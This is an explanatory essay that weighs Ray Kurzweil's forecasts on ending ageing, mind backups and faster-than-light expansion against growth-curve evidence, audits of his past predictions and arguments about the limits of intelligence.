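# Can intelligence overcome death and the speed of light? The claims and the evidence

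## What is claimed, and what kinds of limit are involved

The Singularity, as popularized by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, is a period around 2045 when human minds merged with artificial intelligence will change technology faster than unaided humans can follow. Kurzweil, who has worked on AI for more than sixty years, expects this merger to end death from ageing, let minds survive the loss of their bodies, and send intelligence out across the universe, possibly faster than light. Some of these forecasts could come true while others fail, and he is far more confident in some than in others.

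### The six epochs

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, places the merger in a history of the universe with six epochs. Each epoch stores information in a new way and builds on the products of the one before. Atoms and molecules hold the information in the first epoch, DNA in the second, brains in the third, and human technology in the fourth, the present one. In the fifth, technology merges with human intelligence, and the Singularity begins. In the sixth, intelligence spreads outward from Earth and "saturates" the matter and energy it reaches, by which he means that it rearranges them to do as much computation as physics allows. The first four epochs organize known history, and a reader can accept them without accepting the other two.

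Nearly twenty years later, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept all six epochs and the date of 2045. He also still expected a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029, a date he first gave in 1999. To pass, the machine's side of a typed conversation must be indistinguishable from a person's. Passing the test now opens the fifth epoch, and he expects a direct link between computers in the cloud and the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, to follow in the 2030s. His forecasts of how much intelligence will increase have been less consistent. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a sceptical account of his forecasts, quotes him as predicting a billionfold increase in effective intelligence by 2045, but doesn't show how the figure was calculated. His 2024 figure for the same year is "millions-fold".

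The outline of the scheme in Kurzweil's 2024 book covers the sixth epoch in one sentence, in which intelligence turns ordinary matter into "computronium", matter organised for the greatest possible density of computation. That sentence omits the speed of light, which comes up at once in the 2005 account of the same epoch, but the limit is probably still part of the forecast. In a pre-publication review of the 2024 book, also titled *The Singularity is Nearer*, Daniel S. Smith reports that intelligence could fill the universe by 2200, provided that light speed is no limit. Smith also draws on Kurzweil's earlier books, so the date may be an old one. In a 2025 interview summarised in TWiT's *Beyond AGI*, Kurzweil put computronium more than 20 years away, which sets no latest date.

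### Death

The claim with the firmest date is that people will stop dying of ageing. Kurzweil expects medicine to reach longevity escape velocity, the point at which it adds at least one year of remaining life expectancy per calendar year. Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*, quotes a heading from the 2024 book in which Kurzweil promises this to "diligent people" by around 2030. He had moved the date to 2032 by the time of the TWiT interview. The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?* (2026) reports that he repeated the later date, arguing that computers will be testing treatments on simulated humans by 2030.

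Reaching that point would not make anyone immortal, and Kurzweil does not claim it would. Ynetnews' *'By 2032, we will defeat aging'* (2026) explains that, in his view, people would still die of accidents, violence and infections. Even so, he has suggested that the first person to reach 1,000 may already be alive, according to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024).

A different claim, that people will keep backups of their minds, addresses accidental death. The idea goes back at least to *The Intelligent Universe*, a talk in which Kurzweil (2002) called death a tragedy because all the information in a person is lost. If death is a loss of information, a copy would remedy it. Smith describes backing up a brain to the cloud much as one backs up a document, and Nautilus describes restoring someone into a newly made body after a fatal accident. The claim has two parts, that somebody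 could record a brain in enough detail and that the restored being would be the person who died rather than a very good likeness. Better instruments could settle whether the recording is possible, but nobody has proposed a measurement that would settle whether the restored being is the same person.

Living forever is a stronger claim, and Kurzweil did not make it in 2005. He wrote that people will be able to "live as long as we want", and added in the same sentence that this is subtly different from living forever. Critics who call his forecast a promise of immortality ignore this qualification, though he has done much to encourage that reading. *Fantastic Voyage*, his book with the physician Terry Grossman, is subtitled *Live Long Enough to Live Forever*. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes a definition of the Singularity from his 2005 book that covers a change in the human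 life cycle, "including death itself". The qualification matters because a backup must be stored on a physical machine, so even someone with a thousand copies dies if the machines fail or the energy that runs them is exhausted.

### Light

Kurzweil's claims about light also differ in strength. The mildest is that a mind running on electronics would think at electronic speed. In 2005 Kurzweil compared signals in machines, which travel at close to the speed of light (about 300 million metres per second), with the electrochemical signals in mammalian brains, which travel at about 100 metres per second, a ratio of three million to one. Electronic signals already travel that fast, so this doesn't conflict with physics. However, a mind whose signals travel three million times faster would not necessarily think three million times faster.

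Kurzweil expects such a civilisation's expansion to quickly reach "the maximum speed at which information can travel". In the 2002 talk, he said intelligence would saturate the solar system in the 22nd century and then begin spreading to the rest of the universe. Moving machinery at nearly the speed of light would be extraordinarily hard, but no known law forbids it.

Kurzweil is more cautious about going faster than light. In 2002 he stressed that the idea was "a conjecture at this time", and in 2005 he called a way round the limit "highly speculative". But he was cautious only about whether a loophole exists. If there are even subtle deviations from the limit, he wrote in 2005, we will ultimately harness them.

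Kurzweil said in 2002 that if the speed of light is no barrier, intelligence would saturate the whole universe within 300 years. The figure comes from the growth rate of computing, not from any method of travel. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light years away, so reaching it within 300 years would require travelling at more than 8,000 times the speed of light.

The medical forecast does not depend on faster-than-light travel. John Walker, reviewing the 2005 book on his site Fourmilab, pointed out that its faster-than-light passages are neither relevant to the Singularity nor necessary for it, because the Singularity requires only well-understood physics. That seems right, and a cure for ageing would not make faster-than-light travel any more feasible.

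### What stands in the way

How useful greater intelligence could be depends on the kind of limit it faces. A law of physics applies regardless of an engineer's skill or budget. Relativity, for example, allows no signal to travel faster than light in a vacuum. Such a limit can be passed only if the law is wrong or incomplete, or if nature contains a shortcut that leaves the law intact. Kurzweil broadly accepts this. He said in 2002 that intelligence manipulates natural laws rather than repealing them, and his hopes of exceeding the speed of light rest on undiscovered exceptions and on wormholes, hypothetical tunnels between distant places.

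A proved theorem is a stricter limit, because no discovery about nature can overturn it. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. A superintelligent computer could settle many cases that people cannot, but it would still have no method that settles every case.

Engineering limits reflect what people can build at a given date. In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that chips ran at a few billion cycles per second, and he expected carbon nanotube circuits to reach trillions. No physical law prevented this, but in 2024 he still gave the speed of digital technology as several billion cycles per second, which suggests that an engineering limit can last for decades.

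The remaining kind is the evolved biological limit, which exists because of how bodies happened to develop. Kurzweil's example is the skull, which has room for only about a hundred trillion connections between neurons, a limit that doesn't apply to machines because they have no skull.

Ageing is an evolved limit, like the size of the skull, rather than a law of physics, like the speed of light. A mouse and a bowhead whale are both mammals, built from the same kinds of cell, but a mouse is old at three and a bowhead can live past 200. So the basic chemistry of life does not fix how fast a body declines. Nor does the tendency of closed systems to run down, since a living body takes in energy and can use it for repair. This supports Kurzweil's case, but it shows only that no known law forbids a much longer life, not that anyone can deliver one by 2032. Sarosiek objects that ageing arises from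 interactions among genes, environment and the body's own regulation, and not just from the molecular damage that Kurzweil hopes to repair with nanobots, hypothetical machines of about cell size. An evolved limit that complex could well last longer than many engineering limits.

### Grades of support

The claims also differ in the evidence behind them. A measured result is one observed under known conditions, such as the speed of a nerve signal. An extrapolation extends a measured trend beyond the measured range. The 2032 date is a loose extrapolation. Kurzweil told TWiT that a year of medical progress now gives back about four months of life, and he expects progress to accelerate until it gives back twelve. A conjecture about unknown physics depends on an effect or a law that no experiment has shown.

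Extrapolations and conjectures fail in different ways. If a trend flattens, a forecast based on it may come true late or only in part. Fourmilab's *Books by Kurzweil, Ray* raises this worry about exponential growth in a review from about 2011, since such growth eventually runs into the finite size of atoms, the charge of the electron and the speed of light. A conjecture about physics fails if the effect it proposes doesn't exist, and data about computer prices are irrelevant to whether it exists.

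The table sorts the claims by obstacle and by the best support now available. The entry for backups covers only recording and rebuilding a mind. The grades don't apply to whether the result would be the same person, which is a philosophical question.

| Claim | Kurzweil's date or hedge | Main obstacle | Best support |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more death from ageing | About 2030, later 2032 | Evolved biology | Extrapolation |
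| Survival of accidents through backups | Expected, with no firm date | Engineering | Extrapolation |
| Lasting forever | Set apart from "as long as we want" | Physics: the supply of usable energy | Conjecture |
| Thinking at electronic speed | Part of the merger, by 2045 | Evolved biology, then engineering | Measured for signals, extrapolation for minds |
| Spreading at nearly light speed | After the 22nd century begins | Engineering | Extrapolation, very far beyond the data |
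| Exceeding light speed | "Highly speculative" | Physics | Conjecture |

### Who holds what today

Kurzweil, now 78, is still the chief advocate. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (November 2026) gathered views on whether people can merge their brains with AI and whether they should. Kurzweil answered that humans are by definition the creatures who expand how they think, which bears on whether people should but hardly on whether they can. He also advises Subsense, a company working on brain–computer interfaces, which exchange signals between a brain and a computer.

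Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has made similar but looser claims, which Torres (2026) collects in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*. In 2016 Altman said he would love to have his brain uploaded to the cloud, which he called the "full-on-crazy version" of merging. In 2017 he wrote that humanity could either fade out as the starter program for digital intelligence or work out what a successful merge looks like. In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. Torres suspects that this was meant to soothe a public worried about jobs. The statement neither repeats nor withdraws his earlier talk of uploading. Altman gives no date or mechanism in any of the three remarks, so they are better read as hopes than as forecasts.

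The sceptics doubt different things. Torres grants that uploaded minds would never age, but asks who would own the computers they run on and who would be let in. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whom Fortune contrasts with Kurzweil, thinks that someone who enhances their brain far enough may end their own life without knowing it, because the person who remains may be somebody else. Sarosiek argues that an upload might reproduce a mind's patterns but still lack experience, which she thinks requires a living body.

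That last objection is part of a wider dispute over machine consciousness. Fortune reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told his readers that AIs are not conscious, while Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, expects many researchers to start treating AI systems as serious candidates for consciousness fairly soon. Suleyman's praise for Kurzweil's 2024 book appears on its jacket, so his view on consciousness is not a rejection of Kurzweil's work in general.

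S. Jay Olshansky, who studies human longevity at the University of Illinois Chicago, is the bluntest critic of the claims about ageing. The Ukrainian outlet Channel 24, in *Футуролог каже, що вже скоро тривалість життя зростатиме швидше, ніж ми старіємо* (2026), reports that in November he dismissed longevity escape velocity as voodoo demography. He does expect research on ageing to postpone disease and keep people healthy for longer, but he disagrees with Kurzweil about the pace.

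## How the forecasts are built from growth curves, and how past ones turned out

Since the 1990s, Kurzweil has used a theory he calls the law of accelerating returns to set dates for almost everything he forecasts, from human-level AI to the end of ageing.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that people misjudge the future because they expect it to resemble the present. Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, explained the acceleration as positive feedback, in which the methods produced by one stage of progress help to create the next, so each stage goes faster. Engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper, and now they use computers to design new ones. Kurzweil's law is a generalisation from data, not a law of physics, so it deserves trust only within the range the data cover.

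The data start with the price-performance of computing, which is roughly how many calculations per second a dollar buys. Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor, but Kurzweil's line bends upward. In his 2002 talk, he said that price-performance took three years to double at the start of the twentieth century, two years in the middle and less than one year by 2002. He calls this double exponential growth because the growth rate is itself growing, and he attributes it to cheaper computing attracting more investment. The industry consisted of a handful of projects in the 1940s and had revenues above a trillion dollars by 2005.

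The trend has also continued through several changes of technology. Kurzweil counts chips, whose number of transistors doubles regularly under Moore's law, as the fifth computing technology to sustain it. Transistors were used in radios and other small niches until engineers could shrink vacuum tubes no further, and then they replaced the tubes in computers. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional molecular circuits to replace flat chips in the same way.

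The upward bend has not held up well. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu's *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022) found that calculations per dollar doubled about every two and a half years for graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. That is a sixteenfold gain per decade, compared with a thousandfold for yearly doubling. Computing kept getting much cheaper, but the doubling time for these chips was longer than the one Kurzweil gave for 2002. If the upward bend had continued, it would have been shorter.

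Kurzweil then applies the law to other fields, arguing that they have become information technologies. His best example is the Human Genome Project. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Expect exponential progress*, he recalled that researchers had collected only 1 percent of the genome halfway through the project, and argued that this was on schedule because the data were doubling every year. Seven more doublings take 1 percent past 100 percent, and the project did finish on time. In the same article he called nanotechnology an information technology too. That is a much bigger step, because a sequencing project only has to produce data, while a nanotechnology factory also has to put atoms in the right places.

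For the brain, Kurzweil cites yearly doublings in the resolution of scanners. He also argues that the brain's design is simple enough to work out, because the genome holds only about 800 million bytes, which he reckons would compress to 23 million, less than a word processor takes up. But he estimates that a mature brain holds millions of times more information than the genome, most of it from growth and learning. The genome's small size shows that a brain can grow from little information, but it doesn't show that the grown brain is easy to understand.

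### Two of Kurzweil's sums

In his 2005 book Kurzweil says that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so that a century of progress at the current rate will take only 25 years. Call the current rate 1. After t years the rate is 2^(t/10), and the total progress after T years is

(10 / ln 2) × (2^(T/10) − 1).

Setting this equal to 100 gives T of about 30. Kurzweil gets 25 because he counts in whole decades and credits each with the rate reached at its end. Ten years at double the current rate, ten at four times and five at eight times make 20 + 40 + 40 = 100. The same method gives his figure of 20,000 years of progress for the twenty-first century, whereas smooth doubling gives about 15,000. The difference matters little, because either method gives the twenty-first century about a thousand times as much progress as the twentieth, as Kurzweil says.

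The lack of an agreed way to measure a year of progress is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. Kurzweil takes his doubling from what he calls the rate of paradigm shift, the speed at which new basic methods replace old ones, and he conceded in 2002 that this is harder to measure than computing. The century in his example was also a guess, made by a Nobel laureate who told him that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that they were a century away at the current rate of progress, and converted that into 25 calendar years. Counting from 2002, when he told the story, the machines are due in 2027.

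The historian Michael Bess raises a different objection in *Appendix L*. Kurzweil wrote that the next twenty years' worth of progress would take fourteen years and the twenty after that only seven, and Bess argues that this reasoning soon becomes absurd if taken literally and extended. If every step took half as long as the one before, the steps would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. But if the rate of progress doubles every decade, the third step takes about four and a half years and the fourth more than three, and progress stays finite at every date. Kurzweil makes the same point in the 2005 book, where the Singularity looks like a vertical line only to people living before it.

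His other calculation gives the 300 years for filling the universe. Computing capacity, he says, grows by a factor of at least 10^3 per decade, so over 30 decades it grows by a factor of (10^3)^30 = 10^90. The physicist Seth Lloyd had estimated that all the particles in the universe hold about 10^90 bits, so by then computation would be using all of them.

The multiplication is correct, and it is conservative because it ignores the computers that already exist. The weak point is the assumption that growth continues at the same rate for 300 years, however much matter is available. Once the solar system is saturated, growth needs new matter, and even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light gains volume only with the cube of time. Going from a radius of 100 light years to 1,000 multiplies the volume by a thousand, but it takes 900 years rather than the ten that the exponential requires.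 The exponential can therefore continue only if faster-than-light travel is already possible, and the calculation is no evidence that it is.

### Curves that look alike until they bend

Every exponential in a finite world has to stop somewhere, and the usual alternative is the logistic curve, or S-curve. It describes growth whose speed depends both on how much has already grown and on how much room remains. If M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and α the steepness, then

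X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀))).

Long before the midpoint, the S-curve is almost identical to the exponential M·e^(α(t − t₀)). The relative gap between them depends only on how close the S-curve is to its ceiling. When the S-curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling, the exponential is 11 percent higher. At a quarter it is a third higher, and at half it is twice as high. So with noisy data, a forecaster may be unable to tell the two apart until growth has passed a tenth of its final level.

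The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis bases his case against Kurzweil on this resemblance. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) notes that an exponential fits total US oil production well from 1859 to 1951, but progressively worse after that. He also refitted the US economic output that Kurzweil had treated as exponential, and found that an S-curve did about three times better by a standard measure of error. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but says that a new technology starts a new curve when the old one flattens, and that the final ceiling is too far away to matter before the Singularity. Modis answers that a chain of small S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which also flattens.

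Modis is surely right that growth ends, but he has been no better than Kurzweil at predicting when. He expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33 percent of the population for about a decade, but well over half the world is now online. His fits also depend heavily on the period he chooses. A fit to twentieth-century world population is already flattening, while one that starts at the time of Christ gives a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people. Early data don't reveal the ceiling, and forecasters who know it usually do so from some other fact, such as the size of an atom.

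### The milestone charts

The claim that progress in general is accelerating rests on charts of milestones. Kurzweil plots how long ago each major event happened, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, against the time until the next one. With both scales logarithmic, the points fall close to a straight line, and the gaps shrink from two billion years to 14 years. To show that he hadn't just picked events that fit, he combined fifteen lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. He also used a set of 28 milestones that Modis had derived from those lists.

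Modis himself has since listed the weaknesses of that data. Only twelve of the fifteen lists were independent. One came without dates, so he supplied them, and another consisted of his own guesses. One item came from a biology professor's class assignment on the internet. Only Sagan's list covered the whole period with dates, and the others came from specialists who favoured events in their own subjects. Earlier, in *The Singularity Myth*, Modis had called Kurzweil's book a most exhaustive compilation of the arguments but complained that it lacked scientific rigour.

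Modis also assumes part of his conclusion. He defines a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and he assumes that all milestones are about equally important. The change each one brings is then a constant divided by the time until the next, so milestones that are closer together automatically count as bringing more change.

The most serious problem is that the charts may reflect what people remember rather than how fast things changed. Suppose a historian picks about as many events from the last hundred years as from the nine hundred before that, and as many again from the nine thousand before that. The gaps will shrink toward the present, and the points will lie near a straight line, even if real change never sped up. A historian who chose events the same way in 1900 would have drawn much the same line, with the events crowded near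 1900. Modis raises this possibility himself, after someone told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet. The charts therefore can't establish a doubling every decade. The acceleration may still be real, since the shortening gaps between farming, writing and industry are hard to explain by memory alone.

The exponential trend in milestones has also failed as a forecast. Modis notes in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that it implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none arrived. By 2022 it implied a new one every six days. His S-curve puts the next at about 2033, and he thinks it might be a cluster of advances that includes AI. Someone who already counts today's AI as a milestone would disagree about the date, and there is no rule for deciding who is right.

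### From cheap sequencing to new drugs

The transfer of the law matters most in medicine, where the cost of information and the output of treatments have moved in opposite directions for decades. In the interview *Chasing Immortality* (Hamilton, 2005), Kurzweil said that reading one base pair of DNA, a single letter of the genetic text, cost twelve dollars in 1990 and one cent in 2000. That is about one halving a year, as his theory requires. The cost kept falling after that. At a cent per letter, a human genome of three billion letters would have cost 30 million dollars, and it now costs a few hundred.

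Drug development became less efficient over much of the same period. *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency* (Jack Scannell and colleagues, 2012) found that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. Scannell and colleagues called this Eroom's law, after Moore's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards. *Breaking Eroom's Law* (Michael Ringel and colleagues, 2020) reported that the decline stopped around 2010 and that output per dollar then began to rise. The rise was far slower than a doubling every year.

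One of Kurzweil's own examples shows how the link can fail. He told Hamilton about torcetrapib (misspelled in the printed interview), a drug then in late trials that raises "good" cholesterol by blocking an enzyme. He thought it looked very promising, but added that he wouldn't rely on any single development. The drug did raise good cholesterol, but Pfizer stopped the trial in 2006 because more patients were dying on the drug than without it. Its designers had understood the target well, but finding out what the drug would do to people still meant treating thousands of patients and waiting.

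Economists have found a similar pattern well beyond medicine. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) measured research productivity in various fields by dividing the growth rate by the number of researchers, adjusted for their cost. Doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, research productivity had halved about every 13 years. This is a problem for a theory in which each stage makes the next one easier. Moore's law held because the industry kept adding people and money, which is also how Kurzweil explains faster growth, but sustaining exponential growth this way requires effort to grow exponentially too.

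Critics dispute what Bloom and colleagues measured. Alexey Guzey and colleagues (2021) objected that total factor productivity, the measure behind the economy-wide figure, is a poor gauge of innovation. Teresa Fort and colleagues, in *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025), followed the patents of US firms over several decades and concluded that research still produces ideas as readily as before, but each idea now brings less growth. Even if they are right, their finding wouldn't support a forecast about life expectancy, which depends on what ideas achieve once people use them. A stronger reply for Kurzweil is that AI could supply the extra researchers.

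### The 2005 forecasts in 2026

Some of the dates forecast in the first chapter of the 2005 book have now passed. Kurzweil expected supercomputers to have enough power to emulate human intelligence by 2010, and personal computers by 2020. His 2002 figure for all human brains combined implies about 10^16 calculations per second per brain. Japan's K computer reached that speed in 2011, a year late, but ordinary personal computers were still far short of it in 2020.

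He also wrote that within two decades "we will have a detailed understanding" of how all the brain's regions work. That deadline passed in 2025, and he was wrong by a wide margin, since neuroscientists don't yet have even a complete wiring map of a human brain. He predicted that devices able to make almost any product from cheap raw materials would arrive in the 2020s. Nobody has built one, and with three years left the forecast looks very likely to fail.

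In 2003 James Watson, the codiscoverer of DNA's structure, predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil said it would take five to ten, because scientists had already done it in mice by blocking a gene in fat cells. No such drug reached patients in that time. Effective weight-loss drugs later provided something close to the promised benefit, but they work largely by reducing appetite. One of them, semaglutide, won US approval for obesity in 2021.

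His forecasts about AI have done much better. He forecast that by 2029 an AI would pass the Turing test and, as *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him, "do everything that any human being can do". In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at once, and the judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time. A longer test with expert judges would be harder, and doing everything a human can do is harder still. But AI systems now write complex software and prove theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove, so the 2029 date, which looked eccentric in 1999, is now a fairly ordinary forecast.

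Kurzweil deserves credit for this, although he was partly wrong about the route. He expected engineers to get much of the software of intelligence by reverse-engineering the brain. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, disputed that route. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, he argued that human-level AI needs a detailed understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or something equivalent built from scratch, and he thought that the understanding was unlikely by 2045. He has been right about the brain so far, but developers have made a lot of progress without that understanding by training large neural networks on enormous amounts of text. Kurzweil anticipated some of this in 2002, when he said that a machine would need education and training and could draw on everything on the web.

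His AI forecasts probably did better because more computing directly improves AI models, and developers can test a new model within days. A treatment for ageing needs computing too, but it must also be tested in cells, animals and patients, and patients take years to respond.

### Audits of the older predictions

The target dates have also passed for dozens of earlier predictions in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and outsiders have graded them. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade each on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine people graded for him directly, and a second group graded through the volunteering site Youtopia. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports a later audit by the same method, in which 34 volunteers made 3,078 judgements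 of 105 statements.

| Predictions for | Graders | True or weakly true | Undecided | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Nine direct volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Kurzweil's own scores for 2009 were far higher: 102 right out of 108 by one count and 127 out of 147 by another. Part of the gap comes from how the predictions are worded. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* argues that many of them have so many loopholes that they border on the unfalsifiable. One example is his claim that computers would disappear by 2010, which is false if taken literally and close to trivial if he only meant that devices would get smaller and more popular.

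The outsiders' percentages are also an imperfect measure of foresight. One volunteer noted that the prediction of "intelligent roads" for long-distance travel was counted separately from the prediction that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The first was bold and turned out to be false, but the second was a safe guess and true, so the pair scored 50 percent. Many of the predictions were also likely to be right or wrong together, and nobody graded a rival forecaster from 1999 for comparison. Armstrong thought that even 30 percent was much better than chance for claims this specific, and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who is very poor at judging himself.

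Kurzweil's predictions about virtual reality, including convincing three-dimensional phone calls and all-enveloping artificial touch, did badly in the 2019 audit. A reader who went through both sets of predictions thought that he had overestimated change in hardware and biology and done much better on software, including speech recognition and translation. Some of the failed predictions were merely early. A ten-year delay to a gadget may not matter to a reader of technology news, but many of the people waiting for a cure for ageing would die during a delay that long.

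### The date for escape velocity

The forecast date for longevity escape velocity has moved, but how far depends on which statements are compared. In the 2005 interview, Kurzweil told Hamilton that people would largely master their biology within 15 years and have the tools to maintain their bodies indefinitely within 20 to 25. In *The near-term inevitability of radical life extension and expansion* (2006), he called radical life extension "only a couple of decades away" and based his argument on the yearly doubling of genetic data. Neither statement mentions gaining a year of life for each year that passes.

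That more exact claim appears in a 2006 television interview. The financial writer Andrew Tobias reported it in *Oh, Boy* (2007), writing that in about 15 years adult life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. Kurzweil gave the *Wall Street Journal* the same interval in 2013, in a passage quoted in Fight Aging!'s *A Look at Some of Ray Kurzweil's Predictions on Longevity*. One reader complained there that the threshold was always 15 years away.

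| When he said it | What he forecast | Date implied | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Tools to maintain the body indefinitely | 2025 to 2030 | 20 to 25 |
| 2006 | A year gained per year | About 2021 | 15 |
| 2013 | A year gained per year | About 2028 | 15 |
| 2024 | Escape velocity for "diligent people" | About 2030 | 6 |
| 2025 | Escape velocity | 2032 | 7 |
| 2026 | Escape velocity | 2032 | 6 |

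Between 2006 and 2026, the predicted date for the same claim slipped by about eleven years. The reader's complaint was fair in 2013 but isn't quite fair now, because the predicted date is six years away instead of 15. Compared with the looser 2005 statement, 2032 is only two to seven years late. But he also expected mastery of biology by 2020, which clearly hasn't happened. Heart disease and cancer are still the leading causes of death in rich countries.

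His date for human-level AI, by contrast, has not moved. If the medical date kept moving later at its average rate since 2006, a little over half a year per year, it would arrive around 2039. Four dates are far too few to support that extrapolation, and a breakthrough or a run of failed trials would invalidate it.

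## What greater intelligence can and cannot change

Even if we knew when machines would become far more intelligent than people, that would not settle what they could do. Kurzweil predicts that they will get past any limit that nature allows anyone to pass, and he applies this to the speed of light as well as to the human body.

### The loophole argument

In his 2002 talk, Kurzweil said of ways round the speed of light that "if there are ways, they'll be found", because intelligence can master any mechanism that someone discovers. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

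1. If nature permits a way past a limit, a sufficiently intelligent civilisation will find it and use it.
2. A civilisation merged with AI will be sufficiently intelligent.
3. So if nature permits a way past a limit, that civilisation will find it and use it.

The conclusion follows, but it still begins with "if". To forecast that anyone will outrun light, Kurzweil needs a further premise, that a way exists, and neither of his premises gives any reason to believe it. In terms of probability,

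P(someone passes the limit) = P(a way exists) × P(someone finds and uses it, given that it exists).

More intelligence raises only the second factor, the chance of achieving something if it is possible, and that factor can never exceed 1. Someone who gives a loophole in relativity one chance in a thousand should therefore give faster-than-light travel at most one chance in a thousand, however intelligent machines become. For a much longer human life, the first factor, the chance that it is possible at all, is probably high because some other mammals live far longer than people do, so intelligence could make a large difference.

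The first premise is also weaker than it sounds, because finding a mechanism is easier than using it. Physicists worked out in the late 1930s how the Sun fuses hydrogen, but no power station runs on fusion yet. A way to travel faster than light might exist but need more energy than any civilisation could gather.

Kurzweil's argument about alien civilisations provides weak evidence against a loophole in the light-speed limit. He argued in the same talk that a civilisation needs only a few centuries after its first mechanical computers to fill its region of space with intelligence, and that astronomers see no sign of one that has. If the speed of light were no barrier, such a civilisation could have reached Earth from anywhere in the universe. Kurzweil concludes that humans are probably first, but if older civilisations exist, their absence here suggests that they found no way around the limit.

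### Deutsch's principle and Tipler's reply

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch defends a claim similar to the first premise but more careful. He holds that every physical change either would break a law of nature or is achievable with the right knowledge. If nobody could ever bring about some change, whatever they knew, their failure would be a regularity in nature. Deutsch thinks every regularity has an explanation, which must be a law of nature or follow from one, so a law would rule out the change.

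The claim that enough knowledge can achieve anything the laws of physics don't forbid is persuasive, partly because it counts as forbidden anything that no amount of knowledge could achieve. For the same reason, it doesn't show whether a particular goal is forbidden. A cure for ageing seems achievable, since no known law forbids it. If relativity is right, faster-than-light travel is forbidden, and no amount of knowledge will make it possible.

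Deutsch also applies the principle to changes made in a given time with given resources, so curing ageing may be achievable even if curing it by 2032 with today's laboratories is not. He also doesn't think anyone can foresee what people will discover, because foreseeing a discovery in detail would mean already having made it. His principle is therefore little help in predicting the year of a discovery.

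The physicist Frank Tipler told Kurzweil in person that "you cannot repeal the laws of physics" and that even superintelligent machines can't. Kurzweil had already accepted this in 2002, so they disagree about what the laws are. When Kurzweil listed possible ways round the speed of light, including wormholes, Tipler answered that they contradict the laws as physicists now understand them, and that the people proposing them know they are inventing new laws.

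Tipler proposes a scheme that he says needs no new physical laws. He argues that if the universe were collapsing and machines could control the collapse, they could send signals back and forth across it infinitely many times in a finite period, without any signal travelling faster than light. But the universe is expanding at an increasing rate. Tipler still expects intelligence to take over the universe and end with infinite power, a forecast that could be very unlikely even if it breaks no known law.

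### What slows intelligence when no law forbids the goal

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, discusses the more ordinary obstacles in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (not the sceptical account of Kurzweil's forecasts with the same title). He imagines millions of copies of an AI, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He argues that many projects would gain little from more intelligence because they lack something else, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei sells AI and has a commercial reason to play up its power, which makes his list of five obstacles more credible.

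He begins with the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and experiments often have to run one after another because each depends on the last. If a ten-year project consists of two years of thinking and eight of waiting for experiments, a machine that thinks a hundred times faster would finish the thinking in about a week, but the project would still take eight years.

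Missing data can also limit what greater intelligence achieves. Amodei points out that particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. The lack of data matters a great deal for the speed of light, because finding an exception to relativity would require an observation that relativity can't explain.

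Some systems are also chaotic, which means small errors in measuring them grow exponentially. If the error doubles every day, a measurement a thousand times more precise extends a forecast by only ten days, and one a million times more precise extends it by twenty. Chaos is less of a barrier to control than to prediction, though. A cyclist can't predict every wobble a minute ahead but can correct each one as it comes, and doctors might manage an unpredictable body in a similar way.

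Laws, habits and the need to avoid harming people also slow down many technologies that work. Amodei gives nuclear power and supersonic flight as examples, and he assumes that a well-designed AI would respect such constraints.

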